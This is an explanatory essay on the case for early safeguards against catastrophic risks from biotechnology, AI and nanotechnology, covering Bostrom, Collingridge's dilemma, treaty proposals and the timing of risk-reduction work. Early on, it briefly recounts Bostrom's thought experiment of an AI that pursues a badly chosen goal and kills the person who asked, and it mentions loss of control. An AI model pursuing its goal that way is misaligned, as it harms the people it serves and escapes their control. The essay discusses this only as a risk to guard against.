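# The window of opportunity for early safeguards against nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology risks

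## What is the argument for acting while the risks are small?

In the study of catastrophic risk, a window of opportunity is a period when people can set up a safeguard more cheaply or more reliably than they could later. Since about 2000, a small group of philosophers, scientists and lawyers has argued that such a window is open for biotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology. They hold that the dangers are still small but will grow as the technologies become more capable, so governments and researchers should build safeguards before the first disaster. These pre-emptive safeguards could be rules, institutions, technical measures or agreements. One example would be software that stops a DNA-making machine from producing the genes of smallpox.

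A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the whole world. The threshold is loose, but Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), cites a rule of thumb under which an event that kills 10 million people qualifies and one that kills 10,000 does not. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk, which is more severe, as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not meet his definition, since humanity could recover from it. Nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology are all dual-use, which means that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

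### The three technologies

Biotechnology changes living things or builds new ones. Its older branch moves genes from one organism to another, as in pest-resistant maize, while its newer branch, synthetic biology, writes genes as well as reading them. The researchers cited here most fear a deliberately designed pandemic. In nature, a germ that kills nearly all its hosts runs out of hosts, but Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, argue that engineering could remove this limit. They point to mousepox, a virus that rarely kills mice. In 2001, Australian researchers modified it and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice immune to the original. According to *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief by Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom and five colleagues, the combination to fear in a human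 disease is high lethality, easy spread and a long incubation period, each of which already occurs somewhere in nature.

Artificial intelligence is the effort to make machines do tasks that people do by thinking. When most of this literature appeared, AI meant narrow systems such as chess programs, and the worry was about a general system that could plan in every domain where humans can. A government or company with such a system might gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, or the system might pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill. In Bostrom's example, its makers give it a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Beckstead and Ord wrote in 2014 that general AI existed only in "very primitive forms", which is no longer true.

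The term "nanotechnology" covers both nanoscale materials and molecular manufacturing, which have little to do with each other. Nanoscale materials, with particles up to about a thousandth of the width of a hair, are already sold in more than 800 products by Wilson's count, including sunscreen and tennis rackets. Molecular manufacturing, which would use programmable machines to build products atom by atom, is still only a proposal. Nearly all the fears in this literature are about molecular manufacturing. The most famous is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines escape and consume the living world. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who wrote the nanotechnology chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), regard the accidental version as obsolete, because an efficient factory would need almost none of the parts of a free-roaming replicator. They worry instead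 about war, because a small factory that could build larger factories and then weapons would be cheap, fast to expand and easy to hide, and rivals in such an arms race would have reason to strike first.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument comes down to this:

1. The risk from the technology is small today.
2. The risk will grow as the technology becomes more capable.
3. Safeguards are cheaper or surer if people set them up early.
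4. People already know enough to design some of them.

So they should design those safeguards now.

None of the authors sets out the argument in quite this form, and they rely on different parts of it. The conclusion also requires a judgement that the safeguards are worth their cost, which most of the authors take as obvious given the stakes. The Future of Humanity Institute team did try to estimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. It assumed that world output stays at $70 trillion a year and discounted the future at 3% a year, which makes all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion today (70 divided by 0.03). A catastrophe that destroys a tenth of that output would cost about $200 trillion. If a 10% chance of that catastrophe is spread evenly over a century, the expected loss is $200 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% comes from the guesses of participants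 at an Oxford conference in 2008, and the $200 billion is the value of removing the whole risk. No single safeguard does that, so a government cannot use the estimate to work out what any particular one is worth.

The size of a risk is separate from how easy it is to control. Small risks are often easy to control, because a technology confined to a handful of laboratories, with no industry behind it, can do little damage and meets little opposition to regulation. But nuclear war was a large risk throughout the Cold War, and governments could still restrict the spread of the bomb, since anyone who wants one needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Engineered pandemics were a small risk in 2002, yet Bostrom already doubted that anyone could contain the relevant knowledge, since the mousepox team had quickly published its results in the open literature. For a risk like this, the window for early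 safeguards may have closed before most people knew of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also makes this distinction, basing urgency on the harm already occurring, the speed of spread and, separately, how long the chance to intervene will last.

### How the argument developed

Fears about these technologies came before the argument for acting early. K. Eric Drexler described runaway replicators in 1986. In a 1997 paper for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Mark Gubrud treated molecular nanotechnology and advanced general AI together as problems of international security. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to a wide public.

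Bostrom argued that existential risks require foresight and costly preventive action, because an existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. People have learned to live with fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but he thought this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks. His example was nanotechnology. A destructive nanobot seemed easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so he expected a "period of vulnerability" between the two, in which governments would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. He therefore proposed what he named differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to try to have the defence ready first. He also wanted an international framework to share the costs and, as a last resort, readiness to use force against a state that rejected controls.

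Bostrom called it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, so he did not think the overall danger to humanity was small. The small risk in 2002 was the immediate one, from machines that nobody could yet build. His main reason for acting early was that a failure would be final, not that early safeguards would be cheap.

*How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contains the clearest statement about timing. Sandberg and colleagues thought an engineered pandemic capable of ending humanity was unlikely at the time, but they expected the likelihood to rise as biotechnology improved at a pace close to that of computer chips. They feared that new technologies could become dangerous more quickly than old ones had, and outpace society's ability to control them. The measures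 they listed were modest for so large a risk: safeguards on gene-synthesis equipment, quicker detection of outbreaks, faster drug development, and monitoring of fields such as nanotechnology, with international policies against accidents. They noted that most of these would also help against lesser disasters, so someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could still support them.

Wilson, who trained as a lawyer and worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed something far more demanding, a single binding treaty for all three technologies based on a strong form of the precautionary principle. Under the general principle, authorities may or must act against a grave hazard before scientists have established whether it is real. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would decide whether a technology gave "reasonable grounds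 for concern". If it did, every member state would have to regulate or prohibit it, and the treaty could make its developers responsible for rebutting the concern. Science courts would hear disputes and have to consider minority opinions. Laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens would have to meet the highest safety level, and an oversight body could make researchers redact sensitive details before publication. Wilson wanted every state to join because a ban in one country can move the work to another. He cited Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to be the first to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

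Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, considered possible hosts for a pre-emptive treaty, from the UN General Assembly to the World Health Organization, and found no easy route. They thought that states suffered from "treaty fatigue", which might be overcome by relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe. But an imminent threat leaves little time to negotiate, and a treaty made after a catastrophe would no longer be pre-emptive.

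Three statements from 2014 brought the argument to the public and to policy-makers. Sandberg (2014), writing for a general audience in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, described the risk of somebody deliberately releasing a devastating disease as currently low but bound to rise, because cheaper and better biotechnology would let more groups make diseases worse. He was much less sure about the other two fields. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was the threat on his list most likely to be "massive or just a mirage", and he did not think anyone could judge how likely future nanotechnology was to cause an existential disaster.

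The Future of Humanity Institute team warned that a political reaction may come too late if it starts when a technology is already about to arrive. They also explained why safeguards will not appear automatically when people need them. Protection from a global disaster benefits everyone, so no single country gains enough to justify paying its share. The costs of regulation fall on a few firms, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly and go unnoticed when all goes well. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born.

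Beckstead and Ord, writing in the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, were more careful about AI than much of the earlier literature. They compared two sources of expert opinion. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 of whom replied, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions by 2050, and an 8% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad. About 20 leading researchers who met in 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were sceptical of any "intelligence explosion" and of large-scale loss of control. Beckstead and Ord trusted neither result very far, because people who build AI have no special skill in forecasting its effects on society and the sceptical panel had given no reasons. They concluded only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk and that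 governments should investigate, which falls well short of showing that the risk will grow.

Organizations still call for early action, although these authors' examples are dated. The Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture* (2025) discusses how a partnership led by the G7 countries can stay ahead of dual-use technologies, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants policy-makers to anticipate new technologies "to avoid perpetual catch-up".

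### Why nuclear weapons and terrorism

The authors needed precedents for something that by definition had not happened, and they kept returning to the same two.

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for how quickly a dangerous technology can arrive and how much it can put at risk. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the Future of Humanity Institute team stress that the bombing of Hiroshima followed only six years later. A government that had waited for proof would have had very little time to prepare. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

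The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on materials. A bomb needs rare isotopes and a large industry, so governments can restrict bomb-making by controlling access to the isotopes. The European Leadership Network's *Existential threats beyond the bomb* contrasts this with biotechnology and AI, which may put similar destructive power into the hands of small groups or individuals. The authors generally use the contrast to show that the new technologies are more alarming than the bomb, but it also weakens their case for early safeguards. If nuclear controls worked because a material was scarce, their success is poor evidence that early rules would work for technologies that don't need scarce materials.

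Proponents cite terrorism as evidence that some people would use such power if they had it. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. Sandberg notes that the cult also tried biological weapons, with less success, in the hope of hastening the apocalypse. In his foreword to Bostrom and Ćirković's book, the cosmologist Martin Rees wrote that individuals would soon have far more "leverage" than present-day terrorists, and that a disaster would no longer require an organised network, only one person with the outlook of an arsonist.

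The argument from terrorism is that the intent already exists and only the means are missing. But Sandberg judged, from the numbers available in 2014, that the risk of a global pandemic from bioterrorism was very small. He also pointed out that governments had killed far more people with biological weapons than terrorists had, perhaps 400,000 through Japan's wartime programme alone. Safeguards aimed only at cults and lone fanatics would therefore miss the governments responsible for most of these deaths.

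### Where the argument could fail

Wilson did not accept that all three risks were still small. He classed nanotechnology and AI as future dangers but bioengineering as an immediate one, citing laboratory accidents such as a 1978 smallpox release that killed a woman who worked on the floor above. If he was right, some of the time for early safeguards in biotechnology had already passed when he wrote. The low death toll up to then is weak evidence against him. According to Bostrom and Ćirković, natural disease killed about a million times as many people in the years before 2008 as biological weapons, bioterrorism and laboratory accidents combined, but most of the expected harm from plagues lies in very rare and very large ones. The editors' judgement that AI was not "an ongoing or imminent" catastrophic risk no longer holds.

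Danger also doesn't have to grow with capability. The skills needed to make a more dangerous virus can also improve vaccines, and Bostrom claimed only that defence was not guaranteed to keep pace. Some dangers shrink on closer study. Accidental grey goo was the most vivid fear in the field until better designs for molecular manufacturing left out the free-roaming replicator, and Sandberg expected that other risks that look serious might disappear in the same way. A safeguard against such a risk would have wasted money, and would have done harm if it had held back something useful.

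Even someone who expects the danger to grow may doubt that starting early helps. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because they expect it to arrive late in a burst of AI-driven progress, when people will have much better tools for dealing with it. They would still like a few people to build up expertise. For other problems, such as extreme concentration of power, they think some windows for action will close before those tools arrive. If they are right, advocates of early action have to make the case separately for each technology. Foresight may also achieve nothing. Bostrom conceded that people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

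The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that people know enough to begin. The Future of Humanity Institute team admitted that many of the risks were "still too unknown", and some too distant, for confidence in policies against a specific outcome. Beckstead and Ord called the available measures inevitably speculative. This uncertainty is half of what David Collingridge named the dilemma of control, that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards. The brief therefore recommended more modest steps: research, independent reviews, a culture of safety in laboratories, and institutions able to move quickly once the danger is clearer. These measures do not depend on predicting the disaster correctly. Wilson's treaty depends on prediction much more, because its experts would have to decide which lines of research to restrict while the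 evidence was still thin.

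## How can a safeguard be designed before the danger is understood?

The argument for early safeguards assumes that a young technology is easy to control and that people already know enough about it to choose the controls. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is new, governments could still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Later writers call the early difficulty the information problem and the late one the power problem.

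### The motor car and leaded petrol

Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power and the big sources of air and water pollution, according to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), but he also reviewed the history of the motor car. In July 1908 the House of Lords discussed a Royal Commission's findings on motor traffic. The main complaint, according to Hansard (1908), was dust. Cars threw it over the people who lived beside the roads, above all on Sunday afternoons, and the commission had suggested altering the cars, treating the road surface or regulating speed. These were reasonable answers to a harm that everyone could see. No legislator in 1908 could have asked for limits on exhaust fumes to prevent smog, because the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not discover the link until the 1950s, when Los Angeles, where he worked, already depended on the car.

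Leaded petrol, which Collingridge also wrote about, is a better example of the power problem. Researchers at General Motors first tried lead in 1921 as an additive to stop engines knocking. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, they knew of other additives but expected to make more money from lead, and in 1923 one of them, Thomas Midgley, calculated that a fifth of the petrol market would bring in about $36 million a year. Within a decade the profits were ten times that. When car makers later wanted to fit catalytic converters to clean up exhaust gases, they found that lead ruined the platinum in the converters. In *The rise and fall of leaded petrol*, a Chemistry World columnist recalls with amazement how hard the fuel companies fought to keep the additive.

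But the lead case doesn't fit the information problem very well. Public controversy began in October 1924, after lead poisoned workers at a New Jersey refinery. That was only three years after the first trial, before the fuel dominated the market. Collingridge blamed part of what followed on the "Kehoe problem", which he named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. The official limit for safe exposure came to rest on that one man's findings, and it was wrong. So the ignorance lasted partly because of who did the research and whose results regulators accepted, and more time alone would not have ended it.

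### Why the dilemma threatens the argument

The case for early action rests partly on two premises: that a young technology is easy to control, and that people know enough to control it. Stressing how young the technology is supports the first premise but weakens the second.

At its starkest, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well, because it is always too early or too late. Parson thinks history clearly refutes this. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge never defined "early" and "late" very specifically, and a lot depends on those definitions. A useful window is the period when people know enough to choose a safeguard and its opponents are still too weak to block it. The window is wide if that knowledge takes five years to build up and an industry takes thirty to become entrenched, but there is no window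 if the industry becomes entrenched before people know enough. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the knowledge side of this problem, the difficulty of making out the shape of a distant threat.

### Collingridge's own answer

Most people who cite Collingridge discuss only his dilemma. He also recommended that people stop relying on forecasts and choose technologies whose mistakes they can find and correct. Genus and Stirling studied how his work had been used in writing on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy to get scientists and funders to think about consequences early. They found a great many citations but little engagement with his recommendation.

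Collingridge took the idea from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, who held that scientists make progress by exposing errors rather than proving theories true. Collingridge thought the same of decisions about technology. He rejected the view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand, and he thought it very misleading to express deep ignorance as a single probability. He would probably have objected to the 10% chance of catastrophe behind the Future of Humanity Institute's $200 billion estimate.

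Instead of a forecast, he offered some properties to look for. One is a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy after a decision turns out to be wrong. Where nobody can estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they fail. He also looked for technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people discover a mistake quickly and it costs them little more than the right choice would have. And he wanted societies to keep several technical options available so that they didn't have to depend on one.

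Suppose a country can meet its expected demand for electricity with one plant that costs $10 billion, or with a hundred small units that cost $120 million each. If the forecast is right, the small units cost $2 billion more, but they let the country stop building if it needs less power than expected. If it needs only half, it can stop at fifty units and spend $6 billion, instead of $10 billion on the large plant.

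Planners tend not to see the choice this way, and Collingridge explained why with what he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear blackouts, so they forecast demand generously. Large power stations take years to build, so the planners have to commit to that forecast early. When the stations open, power is plentiful and consumers use more of it, which makes the forecast look correct. The planners never learn whether smaller plants or better insulation would have served just as well, because they consider only the harm of having too little electricity. Collingridge later found similar trouble with system-built tower blocks, giant irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and he gave four warning signs: a long lead time, large units, a lot of capital, and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

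The obvious difficulty is that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them, as Bostrom pointed out about existential risks. A virus that spreads by itself fails Collingridge's test completely, since nobody can recall it. Under the test, societies should keep away from such a technology, and Collingridge did think that they ought to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. Liebert and Schmidt object that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. This objection seems too strong for technologies that come in small, replaceable units, such as solar panels, but it has more force for those that worry writers on catastrophic risk. For these, his advice may be more useful when applied to the safeguard than to the technology, because a government can repeal a bad rule.

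Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for wanting the people a technology affects to have a say in it without explaining how to identify them in advance, or how they would get their way against richer and better organised interests. They also argue that his preference for small steps conflicts with the need for fast, large changes on problems such as climate change. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that this does not remove the tension.

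### How the dilemma has worked in practice

Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He judged each kind of risk by how much people knew about it and how much power they had to act. He concluded that the industrial democracies had done better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

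New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases whose chemistry is known, so regulators can limit the gases without understanding the engine. Regulators tend to lose their first one or two disputes with industry, then win as the harm grows and cleaner methods improve. Parson counts this as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay. Regulators who catch up after sudden or irreversible damage have failed.

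Safeguards for nuclear power and civil aviation relied on much weaker knowledge. Engineers cannot identify every way a reactor might fail, but they can install several layers of protection without knowing which one will matter. It also helps that there are few reactors, that competent organisations run them, and that everyone agrees a meltdown would be terrible. Parson compares Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, with the routine use of coal power. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate projects some 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades is a short record for rare disasters, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain less well controlled. Even so, these precautions worked without a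 good forecast, which is encouraging evidence for early safeguards.

Parson's other group of successes involved risky scientific research. Some experts feared that early genetic engineering or particle accelerator collisions might set off an unstoppable catastrophe. Almost nothing was known about these risks, but a pause was practical because public funders controlled the money and the research community was small. Parson acknowledges that the assessments may have been little more than a ritual and that the good outcome may have been luck.

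Regulators have struggled most in three situations. The first is when scientists discover a new way for a familiar product to cause harm, as they did in the 1970s with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The second is when the harm depends on how people use a product, as with smartphones. The third is when a single name covers too many different activities, and Parson's examples are nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. A rule written for the name will restrict harmless work and miss some dangerous work. This is a difficulty for Wilson's proposal of one treaty for all three, although his expert body could in principle draw finer distinctions.

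Parson would have governments impose controls before they know the right terms, and accept some over-control for a time. When he wrote, hobbyists could buy gene-editing kits for about $200, and he thought the only choices were to intervene earlier in research or to "assume it will all be fine". He argues that regulators must be able to tighten, loosen or redraw the rules as they learn, and that expert bodies should have more authority to do so. He admits that this moves power from elected legislatures to technocrats. Genus and Stirling also want rules that can change, but they think Collingridge was right to distrust experts, and they conclude that democracy itself is the most responsible way to govern innovation.

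### Safeguards that do not depend on a forecast

The safeguards that require the least commitment are the research and ready institutions that the Future of Humanity Institute team recommended. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, would add regular scans for unfamiliar hazards, and organisations in which warnings reach someone who can act on them. Liebert and Schmidt think assessors can begin sooner than Collingridge supposed, because much modern research has a declared practical purpose, which people can debate before there are any consequences to study. The record of such exercises is poor, though. Parson notes that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment were meant to guide decisions in advance, but drifted towards easier questions or turned into procedure. Another hazard is the Kehoe problem, and the best protection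 against it is probably to expect experts to disagree and let them do so in public, as Collingridge suggested.

Legislators can also allow for their own uncertainty when they write a law. A review clause requires them to re-examine a rule by a set date, while an expiry clause ends the rule on that date unless they renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had features of both. Its members review it every five years, and after it had been in force for 25 years they had to decide whether to prolong it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The American ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" lapsed in 2004, ten years after it became law, because Congress did not renew it.

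An expiry clause can lose the main advantage of starting early, which is that legislators can pass the rule while the industry is small. To keep the rule, they must pass it again when the industry is large and its lobbyists need only delay the vote. A rule with a review clause stays in force if the review stalls, so it looks like the safer choice against a catastrophe. Expiry makes more sense for a restriction on research whose danger is still a guess.

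Under planned adaptation, rule-makers decide at the outset who may change a rule and on what evidence. For example, members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals. Within three years, as the science and the substitutes improved, they had tightened this to a complete phase-out. Some AI developers have similarly promised precautions that begin when a model reaches a measured level of capability. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (Meckel, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for relying instead on fixed categories of risk, as if regulators could define the risks in advance. As a thought experiment, the paper describes software that would express each risk as a range of probabilities and update it as data came in, but it warns that such a tool could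 itself create a false sense of security.

Planned adaptation needs a measurable signal that changes before the disaster happens. Scientists could track the ozone layer as it thinned over years, but a deliberate release of an engineered virus might give no comparable warning.

#### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* takes up Bostrom's proposal to have defences ready before the dangers they guard against, and describes three ways one technology can make another safer. It can modify the dangerous technology, as electronic locks on American nuclear weapons did from the 1960s. It can protect people without changing the danger, as a vaccine does. Or it can replace the risky technology, as clean energy replaces coal. The locks are also a warning against adding safety late. The armed forces resented them, took years to adopt them fully,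 and may at one point have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandberg has more faith in speeding up protective technologies than in slowing down dangerous ones. In his survey, bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the rule. They tend to fail when it is cheap, portable and desirable. Bans can also fail for a statistical reason, which he calls the unilateralist curse. Suppose an experiment is too dangerous to do, but each laboratory able to do it has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. If 20 laboratories decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 laboratories it is over 99%. The same arithmetic favours protective technologies. If 20 funders each have a 5% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is about a 64% chance that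 at least one of them will pay for it.

Money can bring some technologies forward. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each gained a decade or more, though both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In a more ordinary case, the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. His clearest example of developing a safeguard before the danger arrives is encryption. Cryptographers saw that a large quantum computer would break most current codes, and they began designing replacements before anyone could build such a computer.

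But somebody has to judge which technologies are protective, and people are often bad at this. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg replies that some cases are easier. Physicists knew long before Hiroshima that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and the danger of making a deadly germ more contagious is obvious without a forecast. He accepts that the approach works badly for general-purpose technologies such as AI, because their effects are too varied to add up. For AI, though, he thinks the right policy is clearly to put safety work ahead of capability work.

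#### Several layers of defence

If nobody knows what form a disaster will take, it makes sense not to depend on stopping it at one point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. To cause extinction, a risk has to get through all three, so its probability is a product:

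p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everybody or prevents recovery. In an invented pandemic with c at 10%, g at 20% and e at 5%, multiplying the three gives a 0.1% chance of extinction. Halving any one of them halves the total. Taking five percentage points off c also halves it, but taking five points off g reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which number people can halve the most times for a given amount of money. The first improvements in any layer are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should normally go to all three layers. They make an exception for a layer that is nearly hopeless. A large asteroid strike is global from the moment it happens, so money would be wasted on response and should go to deflecting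 asteroids and storing food.

Resilience is the layer of defence that depends least on knowing the danger in advance. A self-sufficient shelter or a stock of food may help after a war, an asteroid strike or a plague. But Beckstead has argued that purpose-built shelters would add little, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already offer some protection, and an enemy hunting survivors could find a shelter.

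The layers can also fail together. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes there that they could not use the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which protect against such collisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their method for dividing a budget leaves out interactions of this kind and does not cover how to share money among different risks. Nobody knows c, g or e for an unfamiliar danger, so the formula gives a good reason to spread effort but cannot be used to calculate how much to spend on each layer.

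### Do early rules lock in the wrong design?

Critics of early regulation argue, with some evidence, that rules written before a danger is understood will be bad and hard to repeal. American legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research using static definitions, but Parson notes that scientists easily worked around them. A 1908 motoring law aimed at dust would have done nothing about smog. The usual reply is that these examples count only against rigid rules. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, began with targets that were too weak, and its members later strengthened them.

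The reply is right about the wording of a rule, but rules acquire defenders just as technologies do. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban, and Sandberg's history has several other cases of established firms using a ban to keep out a competitor. A restriction can also keep people from learning what they would need to know to correct it. Drug prohibition did little to stop people making and using drugs but drastically reduced scientific research on them. Some effects even outlast the rule, as when the American government placed inventions under secrecy orders and other inventors built on them less, even after it lifted the orders. A flexible rule is therefore less reversible than it looks, and regulators who want to keep learning should probably allow supervised research under almost any restriction.

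Flexible rules can also be weakened by pressure from people who profit from loosening them, a problem that matters more for catastrophic risks. Parson cites work by the ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters on fisheries and similar resources. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and the people who profit from fishing press officials to settle each doubt in favour of a larger catch. The limit keeps rising, and the stock declines despite laws meant to protect it. An adjustable rule for a profitable technology would face the same pressure. One answer is to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen, for instance by letting a regulator tighten it alone but requiring a legislature to agree before it is loosened. Mistaken restrictions would then last longer. That may be acceptable where the alternative is a pandemic that cannot be undone, but harder to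 justify where the danger, like accidental grey goo, may disappear on closer study.

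## When is early work worth more than later work?

Even a flexible safeguard takes time and money to design, and people could spend both later, when they know more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that people can judge which work is useful more accurately when the threat is close. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

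Ord weighed this against four effects that favour early work. The first is course setting, since a movement heading the wrong way loses less if somebody corrects it early. The second is self-improvement, since a person who trains at twenty has longer to use the training than one who trains at fifty. The third is growth, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. The fourth is serial depth, his term for work in which each stage has to wait for the one before. He was least sure how much serial depth mattered, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

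Ord concluded that people should begin by setting a direction and building up skills, money, supporters and political influence, which they can later apply to whatever danger turns out to matter most, and should leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These figures are guesses, and they depend on the danger being far away. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading AI researchers. He also allowed for some early technical research to find out whether a risk is credible or to win academic respect for the subject.

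Ord's advice fits the modest steps that the Future of Humanity Institute team recommended better than it fits Wilson's treaty. But Ord was writing about labour, and treaties probably depend more than research does on steps that must happen in sequence. States have to agree on a text, then ratify it, then train inspectors, and extra diplomats can't do much to shorten the process.

### If the danger comes early

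Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added another reason to do specific work sooner, which is that nobody knows when a danger will arrive. If dangerous AI is sixty years away, many people will have time to work on it, but if it is ten years away, only people working now or soon can help, so one extra researcher is a larger share of the total effort.

He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years after 2015. To value an extra unit of work, he started from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of the problem. Making AI safe might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. If each tenfold range is about equally likely to contain the answer, every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. That chance therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, x:

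chance of success = a + b ln x

The slope of this curve is b/x, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work already done. Going from 100 to 101 researcher-years adds about ten times as much value as going from 1,000 to 1,001.

The value of extra work on either scenario is then p × n / r. Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total effort that people will have put in by the time they need a solution. Dividing the value for "soon" by the value for "later" gives:

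v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late scenario would receive 10 times as much effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these guesses extra direct work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as on the late one.

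This calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each field grows exponentially from whatever size it has reached. Anyone who raises the total work done so far by 1% then leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Under the logarithmic rule, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI arrives in ten years or fifty. Future effort drops out of the comparison, and what counts is the work already done, h, because one extra unit is a bigger percentage of a smaller field:

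v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

The median guess was that the later problem had received 3 times as much work, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. With growth included, work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

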